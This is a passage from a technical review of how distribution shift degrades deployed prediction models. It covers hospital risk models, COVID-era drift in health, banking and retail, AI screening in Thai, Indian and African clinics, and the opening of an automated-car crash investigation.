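Kopanitsa then compared the monthly calibration slopes with measurements of the patients and of the data feed. The patient measurements included demographics and how common the outcome was. The data-feed measurements covered how many inputs were missing when the model ran, how late inputs arrived and which were available at all. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure was 0.35 for late inputs, 0.18 for a change in how common the outcome was and 0.05 for demographics. Systems A and B increasingly lacked recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, the data-feed measurements accounted for a further 21% to 28% of the variation in performance and the patient measurements for 5% to 7%.

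This is the most direct evidence so far that routine data handling can matter more than patient mix, but it comes from a single organisation. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether the same products decline elsewhere. The results are only associations. Each system supplied at most 24 monthly observations, and two quantities that both change over the same months will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis adjusted for time, but that removes only a steady trend. The patient measurements were fairly coarse and may have missed changes in how ill patients were. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so the four systems studied may not be typical of maintained models.

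### When a model changes the outcomes used to score it

A model that prompts effective treatment can appear to be failing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 40% risk of deteriorating, 900 have a 5% risk, and the model estimates every risk correctly. Without alerts, 40 of the first group and 45 of the second would deteriorate, and the model's AUROC would be 0.70. If doctors receive an alert for every patient whose risk is above 30%, and their treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 of the first group deteriorate. The model then appears to have predicted twice as many cases in that group as occurred, and its AUROC falls to 0.61, even though the alerts led to treatment that prevented 20 cases.

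Retraining on these records would be dangerous. The new model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the first group, which is below the alert threshold. Doctors would get no alert and give no early treatment, and 40 of the 100 would deteriorate again.

This has happened in practice, at least in part. Kopanitsa cites a 2026 report by Day and colleagues of an algorithm whose clinical success created a feedback loop in its outcome labels and made it harder to retrain. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a British heart-attack model called T-MACS, predicts that using the model will degrade its performance for a similar reason. Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when an alert leads doctors to order the tests that define sepsis.

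Feedback might explain some of Kopanitsa's results. The largest falls in calibration slope were in System A, which put high-risk patients on a list for the ward team, and System B, which sent alerts. If staff acted on high scores and their treatment worked, the slope would fall even with a perfect data feed. How often staff acknowledged or dismissed System B's alerts had little connection with its slope, but those responses don't show whether treatment helped. Kopanitsa did not model the feedback and lists this omission as a limitation.

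### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

Hospitals can count missing and late inputs as soon as a model runs, which makes these counts attractive as an early warning. In Kopanitsa's systems, missing and late inputs worsened before calibration did or at the same time. Calibration checks need outcomes, which took one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. These delays were short compared with the many months over which calibration declined, so regular checks would also have caught the problem, but later.

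Hospitals can also check for changes in the model's outputs. Subasri and colleagues ran recent patients through their Toronto mortality model and tested whether the outputs from the past 14 days had the same distribution as those from the development data. The test detected the changes in blood testing, differences between age groups and differences in where patients had been admitted from, without using data on who had died. But a detected shift may be harmless, and staff who have to investigate every one will soon tire of the alerts.

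*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to raise an alarm only when a model's accuracy has probably fallen. The monitor generates many variants of the model's final layer that are all plausible given the development data, then finds the one that disagrees most often with the model's own answers. Repeating this on samples of familiar data gives a normal range for the disagreement, and the monitor raises an alarm if the disagreement on new patients is higher than in, say, 95% of those samples. The reasoning is that when plausible variants disagree about new patients, the development data were not enough to determine the right answer for them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed.

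A monitor that tracks only a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect better treatment that lowers the death rate without changing the inputs. For EuroSCORE, such a monitor would have been misleading. The model's average predicted risk was rising while the death rate fell, so anyone watching the outputs would have concluded that more patients were going to die.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs one test a month at the usual 5% significance level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years, even if nothing changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls current practice "ad hoc, sporadic, and reactive" and argues for tests with known error rates. Hospitals also need to run these tests separately for each patient group. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a stable average can conceal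 a decline among vulnerable patients.

### Recalibration and retraining

The cheapest repair is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. With p as the predicted risk and p′ as the corrected one, a common formula is

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p)),

where the hospital chooses a and b to fit recent outcomes. In the treatment example, setting b to 1 and a to −0.8 turns predictions of 4%, 12% and 30% into 1.8%, 5.8% and 16%. These are close to the true risks, and doctors would again treat only the 100 patients who meet their rule.

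For years, the US Veterans Affairs system has recalibrated its mortality model annually to keep up with changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*. It uses the model to compare hospitals rather than to choose treatments, so the predictions are less likely to alter the outcomes.

Recalibration with any positive b leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it would not recover the 0.07 that System D lost in AUROC. If missing inputs caused that loss, the hospital should repair the data feed before retraining, because otherwise retraining would fit the model to faulty data.

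Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make matters worse. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which recalibration harmed calibration because covariate shift was mistaken for a change in prevalence. Suppose a new scanner makes images look slightly more suspicious, and the model's scores rise. An automatic correction based on the assumption that the disease has become more common will push the predicted risks even higher. A sample of confirmed diagnoses would expose the mistake, but automatic correction is appealing because it can be done without waiting for those diagnoses.

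*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) warns that fully retraining a model on only recent patients may cause overfitting, because the new dataset is often small. Keeping all the old data avoids that, but can leave the model fitted to outdated patterns, as happened after the Boston hospital changed its software. A compromise is to start from the existing model and adjust it with new data. Subasri and colleagues updated their model this way whenever the monitor detected a shift, and compared it with an unchanged copy during the pandemic.

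The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 from updating is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, when it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups. Either the model had collapsed almost to chance or the figure is wrong. The gain of about 0.04 from training on all seven hospitals together is a more plausible guide to what extra data can achieve. The hospital also has to test an updated model on recent patients before anyone relies on it, because it is a new model.

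## The COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment

Slow drift is hard to trace to a cause because patients, equipment and record-keeping all change a little over the same months. In the spring of 2020 they changed greatly within weeks. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, cite a 57% fall in visits to UK emergency departments in April. The pandemic was a natural experiment, an outside event that changed conditions at a known time without anyone arranging it. The virus did not alter the models themselves, so a sudden change in their performance pointed to the changed conditions. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals, banks and shops at about the same time, so researchers could look for the same sudden change in unrelated systems.

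### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The University of Michigan switched off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis model alerts in Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and two weeks later it reached 23%.

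Part of this rise came from the hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a different way.

The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls them spurious and explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, since a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant a virus. However, Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas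 and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of COVID-positive admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals. Many alerts may therefore have correctly identified dangerously ill patients but prompted a response that hospitals had designed for bacterial infections.

Between early 2020 and late 2022, the death rate from COVID-related sepsis fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model trained on data from the first wave would have overestimated the risk of death from COVID-related sepsis two years later.

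### Emergency visits and surgery

Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. When a nurse first assessed a patient, the model predicted whether the hospital would admit them. Its AUROC was 0.856 on visits after the training period but before the pandemic, and 0.826 on visits during the pandemic, a small but statistically significant drop.

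All three parts of the distribution seem to have changed. Fewer people walked in, and fewer came with wounds or other injuries. Those who came were more likely to need admission. The meaning of some inputs probably changed too, because the record system at first had no category for COVID-19. Staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and noted the breathing symptoms in another field, so "unwell adult" now covered many patients with a new disease.

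Average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose because a larger share of patients needed admission, even though the model was getting worse. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model raised more false alarms among patients who went home. A hospital that monitored only precision would have thought the model had improved.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used data from 2014 to 2019 to build 269 models that predict death in hospital after surgery. The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The inputs changed, but about 1% of patients died in both periods, so label shift does not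 explain the decline.

The size of that second drop is doubtful. All 269 models were tested on the same pandemic sample, in which only 22 patients died, so their agreement adds little certainty. Early 2020 also seems to have been unusually easy to predict. On the 2014–2019 validation data, the average area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.12.

Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make their models more robust in advance. They gave recent cases more weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaled the numerical inputs. None of these methods prevented the decline, which is unsurprising because data from 2019 could not reflect what happened in 2020.

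### When the dates do not quite fit

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called CAN to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues studied the score in about 5.5 million veterans a year in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025). They recalculated the scores each December, flagged the highest-scoring tenth of patients and checked their outcomes the following March.

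| Scored in December | Veterans with the outcome | Flagged veterans with the outcome | Share of all cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The score flagged about a tenth of veterans throughout, and its AUROC was stable, so nearly all of the fall in the third column comes from the outcome becoming rarer. By the end, the score was producing about 18,000 more false alarms a year than at the start. Ordinary recalibration would not help, because the score would still flag the same people.

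The pandemic cannot fully explain the decline that Kolla and colleagues link to it, because the largest drop came too early. They followed the veterans scored in December 2019 until March 2020, and the pandemic disrupted American hospitals only near the end of that period. Even if no veteran had entered hospital or died in the last two weeks, the outcome rate would have fallen by only about 15%, but it fell by 20%. A change in how the data were recorded may also have contributed.

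A hospital in Perth, Western Australia, offers a better test of timing because the state's first major COVID-19 wave came in early 2022. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Performance began to decline in 2020 but was worst in the first quarter of 2022. Because this low point coincided with a local outbreak two years after Europe's, it is stronger evidence for the pandemic's role than another drop in April 2020 would be.

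### Banks and shops

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. The Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models.

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, say the harm to banks' models came from upheavals such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone or reduce payments. Banks had to recalibrate both traditional and machine-learning models. Unemployment can change who applies for credit and how many borrowers default. Forbearance can change the meaning of a payment record, because a borrower who seems up to date may have permission not to pay.

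UK government support also changed which businesses could borrow. The state fully guaranteed "Bounce Back" loans, and lenders issued them without checking whether borrowers were creditworthy. A credit model trained on borrowers who had passed the usual checks would therefore have to score many businesses that might have failed those checks.

The survey is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but weak evidence of how serious it was. Banks could report a small or large effect, but they did not report how much accuracy their models had lost. The published figure also combines all types of model, so it does not show whether credit scoring was affected more than fraud detection.

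Kagerbauer and colleagues cite reports that companies also had to adjust their sales models when lockdown changed customers' behaviour. With this kind of concept shift, a shop that forecast demand from the previous spring's sales would, for example, order too many office clothes. A fraud detector trained to flag sudden bursts of online orders would block honest customers who could no longer visit shops.

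### Models that held up

Some models kept working because little changed for the people they covered. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts infections caught in rehabilitation hospitals. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.71 during the pandemic, and neither the main inputs nor the infection rate changed significantly. *Prediction of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in older patients with insomnia* (2025) found no significant difference in its model's performance between 2019 and 2020. It suggests that lockdown made little difference to these patients because they seldom left home anyway.

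Other models performed about as well as before even though their inputs did change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a model that looks for 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays at a hospital system near Toronto. A drift detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average AUROC barely changed. This is probably because a cloudy patch on the lung calls for the same label whatever causes it, which makes this mostly covariate shift. Performance on individual abnormalities may have dropped more, since their scores changed more than the average did when Kore and colleagues simulated other shifts. Models built to diagnose COVID-19 itself had a harder task and often relied on shortcuts.

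A model can also remain accurate because its inputs are highly informative. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) used only what doctors knew at diagnosis to predict death from any cause within a year among people with a common type of lung cancer. The model had an AUROC of 0.840 on later patients and needed no recalibration, although treatment delays had grown. Observed mortality ranged from 1.9% in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk to 81.8% in the highest tenth. With differences that large, moderate changes in care would do little to change how patients rank by risk.

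Combining several forecasting methods can give steadier results but make forecasts less accurate in normal years. In *Forecasting the Dialysis Burden in Japan* (2026), one method missed the number of dialysis patients by 0.09% in 2018–19 and by 1.67% during the pandemic, in 2020–22. A weighted average of several methods missed by 0.71% in the first period and 0.62% in the second.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

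Hospitals changed their staffing, policies and records at the same time as their patients changed. In Southampton, doctors began using vital signs such as breathing rate to judge the risk of COVID-19, and staff recorded these signs for many more patients. Whether a patient is admitted depends on free beds and hospital policy as well as on illness. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether their model did worse because more patients were of a kind for which it had always been less accurate, or because doctors now made different decisions about similar patients.

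Kolla and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately in the veterans' data either, because fewer clinic visits meant fewer blood tests. They also had no unaffected group of hospitals to show what would have happened without the pandemic.

The choice of period also affects what a study finds. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in their Toronto data when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but they found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows. A study that averages over a year can therefore miss a failure that lasted a month, while a study of April alone would exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses in an ordinary year.

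### The second shift

Retraining on pandemic data creates a new risk because the pandemic's conditions did not last. Suppose an emergency department normally admits 30% of its patients, then 45% for six months, then 30% again. A model retrained on those six months would predict 50% too many admissions once the rate returned to 30%. A model retrained on the last four years, including those six months, would predict about 32%, which is nearly right after the crisis but would have been far too low during it. The best amount of past data to use depends on how long the new conditions will last, which nobody knew in 2020.

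Newer training data was not always better. *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality* (2025) used records of 1.06 million people to predict who was infected. On cases from 2022, a logistic regression model had an AUROC of 0.675 when trained on data from the same year, 0.648 when trained on 2020 data, and 0.604 when trained on 2021 data. Random forests ranked in the same order, though the 2020 and 2021 versions were nearly equal. Even within 2020, a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths using cases up to October did worse in November and December, according to *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*.

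Going back to a model from before the pandemic did not always work either. *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* (2026) tested forecasts for Taiwan based on data from 2008 to 2018. They were 2% too high in 2019 but 40% too high over 2019 to 2024. Its figures for overlapping periods imply that the forecasts for 2024 alone were nearly double the true number, so the pre-pandemic pattern had still not returned. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) also found that forecasts became considerably less accurate after the pandemic, but it had only one year of post-pandemic data, which was too little to retrain on.

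*Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* (2025) reports that a model of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, performed badly in Thailand in 2021 but returned to its earlier level in 2022, with an AUROC of 0.951. Such a recovery is a good reason to keep the old version of a model after retraining and to test both versions on new cases.

Regular retraining still helped in Perth. Williams and colleagues added up each patient's predicted chance of admission to forecast how many beds the hospital would need. The unchanged model was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, while models retrained every three or six months were wrong by 4 to 4.5. The retrained models' errors still grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data and so gave recent changes little weight. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got their best results by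 training on the most recent 60 days of data, but training for longer on it made the model overfit and lose what it had learned before.

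## Field studies of AI moved from rich countries to low-resource clinics

Most of the hospitals described so far had modern equipment, fast networks and fairly complete records. Clinics in poorer countries often lack all three, and they see a different mix of diseases. They also have the most to gain from software that can do part of a specialist's job. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google tested an eye-screening system there.

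### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Early treatment can save a patient's sight. Google's system grades the damage from a photograph, and its developers used more than 130,000 images from the EyePACS collection and three Indian hospital datasets. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of the system's early tests. On 9,963 American images in 2016, the more sensitive of two settings detected 97.5% of the disease that required referral, with a specificity of 93.4%.

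The system then did just as well on stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. But all 25,326 images in that test were clear enough to grade, so the test could not measure how the system would handle a bad photograph.

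Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. Before the clinics had it, nurses emailed photographs to an eye doctor in batches and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. The system could answer within minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The AI researcher Andrew Ng notes in *From Proof of Concept to Production* that some clinics left the ceiling lights on.

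This is covariate shift in image quality. The system rejected images that it might have misdiagnosed, which was safer than having to assign every image to a known class. But a rejected image meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses also spent time retaking or editing photographs that they thought showed healthy eyes. One nurse who couldn't get a single clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis based on both.

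Slow internet was a separate problem. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one image per eye, that limits a clinic to between 20 and 30 patients an hour, even if every photograph is usable. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours. A test on stored images would have missed this problem too, although it is not distribution shift, because a slow upload doesn't change the image.

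The team's first remedy was to have eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, without changing the model. A blurred photograph then no longer led automatically to a referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

The Thai fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study that found the system accurate, although many readers took the fieldwork as proof that the system had failed outside the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and specificity was about 95% for both. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected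 images in the prospective study at 8% to 39%. A system that rejects so many images can be a nuisance even if it is accurate on those it accepts, so the fieldwork and the accuracy results are compatible.

### When nobody can act on the result

In the prospective study, 31.5% of patients got a referral for eye disease, an unreadable image or poor vision. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, or about 2.7 million. At the same referral rate, that would produce roughly 850,000 referrals a year, or 4,250 for each retinal specialist. General eye doctors could take many of these patients, but a faster screening test would move the backlog from screening to follow-up care without reducing it.

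*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary published with the study, similarly warns that specialist care may be unavailable after a referral, and that clinics without shared electronic records have no standard way to pass on the result. Ng reports that some Thai patients had already been reluctant to use the system because a bad result might send them straight to a hospital, which would take time and money.

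Quick results can also help patients get care. Retinal Physician cites a review in which AI screening made patients more likely to attend follow-up appointments. A nurse who can discuss the result while the patient is still in the room is more likely to persuade them to go than one who has to find them two weeks later.

### Six hundred thousand patients in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 images taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For the two most severe grades of retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it missed nobody with severe disease in the sample.

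This is one of the best results for any medical AI in routine use, and conditions at Aravind probably helped. The development data included Indian patients, and the staff worked for a specialist eye hospital. They took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if every attempt failed.

The system still rejected 947 of the sampled images (20.9%) as too poor to grade for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. It therefore rejected at least 351 images that the graders could read. It also rejected more images than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third of images, perhaps because cataracts and narrow pupils are more common at that age. Brant and colleagues point out that each institution could adjust the quality standard, but a looser standard would let through images on which the system is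 probably less accurate.

The accuracy figures leave out unreadable images and images on which the three graders disagreed. These are likely the hardest cases, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes an algorithm that researchers in Singapore developed on hospital images taken through widened pupils. Field workers with little training then went house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without using eye drops. The algorithm identified only 62.7% of the eyes that needed a referral, and 29.6% of the eyes it flagged needed one. The camera, the operators, the pupils and the patients all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the study which change did the most harm.

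Results also depend heavily on the product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems for use in Indian public clinics and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. Results vary by product in rich countries too. *Retinal Physician* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on American veterans in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

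### One tuberculosis threshold at two sites

Tuberculosis programmes use software to score chest X-rays, and people who score above a threshold get a sputum test for the bacteria. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 such products on 774 people from a national survey in South Africa. In an earlier evaluation, one of the products, CAD4TB, had caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In South Africa the same version caught only 64% at that threshold, and the threshold had to be lowered to 3 to catch 90%.

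Suppose two sites each screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 have tuberculosis, and both set the software's threshold at 50. The first site resembles the earlier evaluation, so the software finds 180 cases and misses 20. The second resembles South Africa, so the software finds 128 and misses 72. Prevalence does not explain the difference, because it is the same at both sites.

If the second site lowers its threshold to 12, it will find 162 cases and send about 3,040 people for a sputum test. A threshold of 3 would find 180 cases but send about 4,520 people. The last 18 cases would cost around 82 tests each, which one programme might gladly pay for and another could not afford. (These figures assume that everyone screened has symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, as in the South African sample. In the general public there would be fewer false alarms.)

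The scores probably differ because the patients were different. The earlier evaluation looked at triage, where people generally seek care because they feel ill. In the South African survey, 57% of those with tuberculosis reported no symptoms, and early disease tends to leave fainter marks on an X-ray.

Past tuberculosis also affects accuracy, because the disease scars the lungs. At a threshold of 0.5 out of 1, a product called qXR correctly cleared 87% of uninfected people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37% of those who had. HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, and the products were generally worse at ranking patients with HIV. That difference could be due to chance, since only 142 people in the sample were known to have the virus, but earlier studies of CAD4TB had found a significant difference.

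The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended since 2021 that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, though it rates the recommendation as conditional and the evidence as low-certainty. It advises against using one threshold everywhere. The guidance, as summarised in the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, is that a programme should decide what share of cases it needs to catch, then use local data to find the threshold that achieves this. WHO has published a toolkit for doing so, but using it requires a full research study, which many programmes lack the staff and money to run.

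*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières team in Manila set the referral threshold for CAD4TB, a TB detection program. The team ran the software on 641 old X-rays and looked for the threshold that would refer the same share of people as its radiologists had, about 35%. That was also the most the laboratory could handle, at 30 tests a day. The team started slightly below that threshold, at 25, and raised it to 28 after two weeks because too many people were being referred. Eight months later it moved to 32, having found only seven cases among 473 samples from people who scored between 28 and 31.

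At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, the software would have missed 88 of the 340 cases that the team found among people scoring 28 or more. This understates the number missed, because people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms never gave a sample. The Manila method suits a programme with a fixed laboratory budget, but it cannot show how many cases the programme misses.

### COVID-19 models from Britain in Vietnam

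Moving the threshold cannot help a model that ranks the new patients badly, which instead needs retraining on local data. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied fairness in chest X-rays, examined both threshold changes and retraining. They adapted COVID-19 triage models trained on British patients for use at hospitals for tropical diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

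Such a move can make a model less accurate even if the virus is the same. Many patients without COVID-19 in a British emergency department have injuries or heart trouble, whereas most of those in a hospital for infectious diseases have some other infection. Other infections can produce similar fevers and blood counts, which makes COVID-19 harder for the model to distinguish. The new hospital may also not run every blood test that the model uses. Developers then have to fill in a typical value or leave the input out, and both reduce accuracy.

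*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports how well models performed on a related task, predicting which COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries would die or need intensive care. One model had an AUROC of 0.76, almost the same as in an earlier study of 18 middle- and high-income countries, but its calibration slope was only 0.55, meaning its predicted risks were far too extreme. Recalibration could correct this without retraining, but each hospital would need to use its own outcome data because every model's performance varied between countries.

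### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Its first decision-support software used fixed decision trees, which covered some common conditions but not the variety of patients who came in. Penda then worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a large language model that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, while the clinician makes all the decisions.

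*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians who had an AI assistant with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

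This is encouraging for a general model not built for Kenya. But the reviewers worked from written notes, so part of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Penda is also far from a typical low-resource clinic. It had spent years on its electronic records and had tried an earlier assistant based on a language model. It learned from that trial to avoid tiring clinicians with alerts and to work with them on using the tool.

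The design also protected the model from language differences, a likely source of shift. The model receives medical notes that a clinician has written from the patient's account. A chatbot that patients used directly would have to process Swahili, local slang and mixtures of both with English, all of which are much scarcer than standard English in training text.

### What the field studies could not measure

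Retrospective datasets contain only what people recorded and kept. They leave out blurred photographs, patients who went home and laboratories that ran out of capacity, which is why the Thai system looked ready in 2019. A field study can observe all of these, but usually at only a few sites. Those sites tend to have the support of a strong organisation, such as Aravind or Penda, so the results may overstate how well a system would work in an ordinary rural clinic.

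Companies were also heavily involved in studying their own products. Google employees helped write all the studies of its eye-screening system described here, and OpenAI employees helped write the Penda study. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and Google did publish the unflattering Thai fieldwork, but other deployments that went badly may have gone unreported. The South African comparison is more independent because the researchers ran the software themselves and kept the X-rays from the developers.

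Missing diagnoses are harder to correct for. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used qXR to screen 52,835 people in Uganda and found 382 cases of tuberculosis. They did not ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1, so they had to assume how many of them had the disease. If 0.1% did, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 caught 79.1% of all cases. If 0.3% did, which is the estimated national rate, it caught only 65.6%. Testing 1,000 of the low scorers would hardly show which assumption is right, because the expected number of cases is one under the first and three under the second. Testing 10,000 probably would, but few screening programmes can spare that many tests for people who almost certainly don't have tuberculosis.

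## Crash and recall investigations: automated cars in unusual road scenes

When a car crashes, investigators know that something went wrong, whereas a tuberculosis programme may never learn which cases its software missed. An automated car also keeps detailed records of what it did. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. For an automated car, a recall usually means that the company updates the software and files a public report.

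### What investigators can recover

One of the fullest records is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor data, its classification of each object, the paths it predicted and the actions it planned, along with video from inside and outside the car. Investigators knew which version of the software was running. They also checked Uber's data on the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate built-in recorders, and the data agreed.

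Crash and recall records can show which step failed and what followed, but not how often the same thing would happen. If a fleet has had one crash of a certain kind in 10 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one crash in 400 million miles to one in 1.8 million. Investigators also pick cases because they ended badly, so their files contain few similar scenes that cars handled safely.

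### A pedestrian outside a crossing

The Uber car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
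| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
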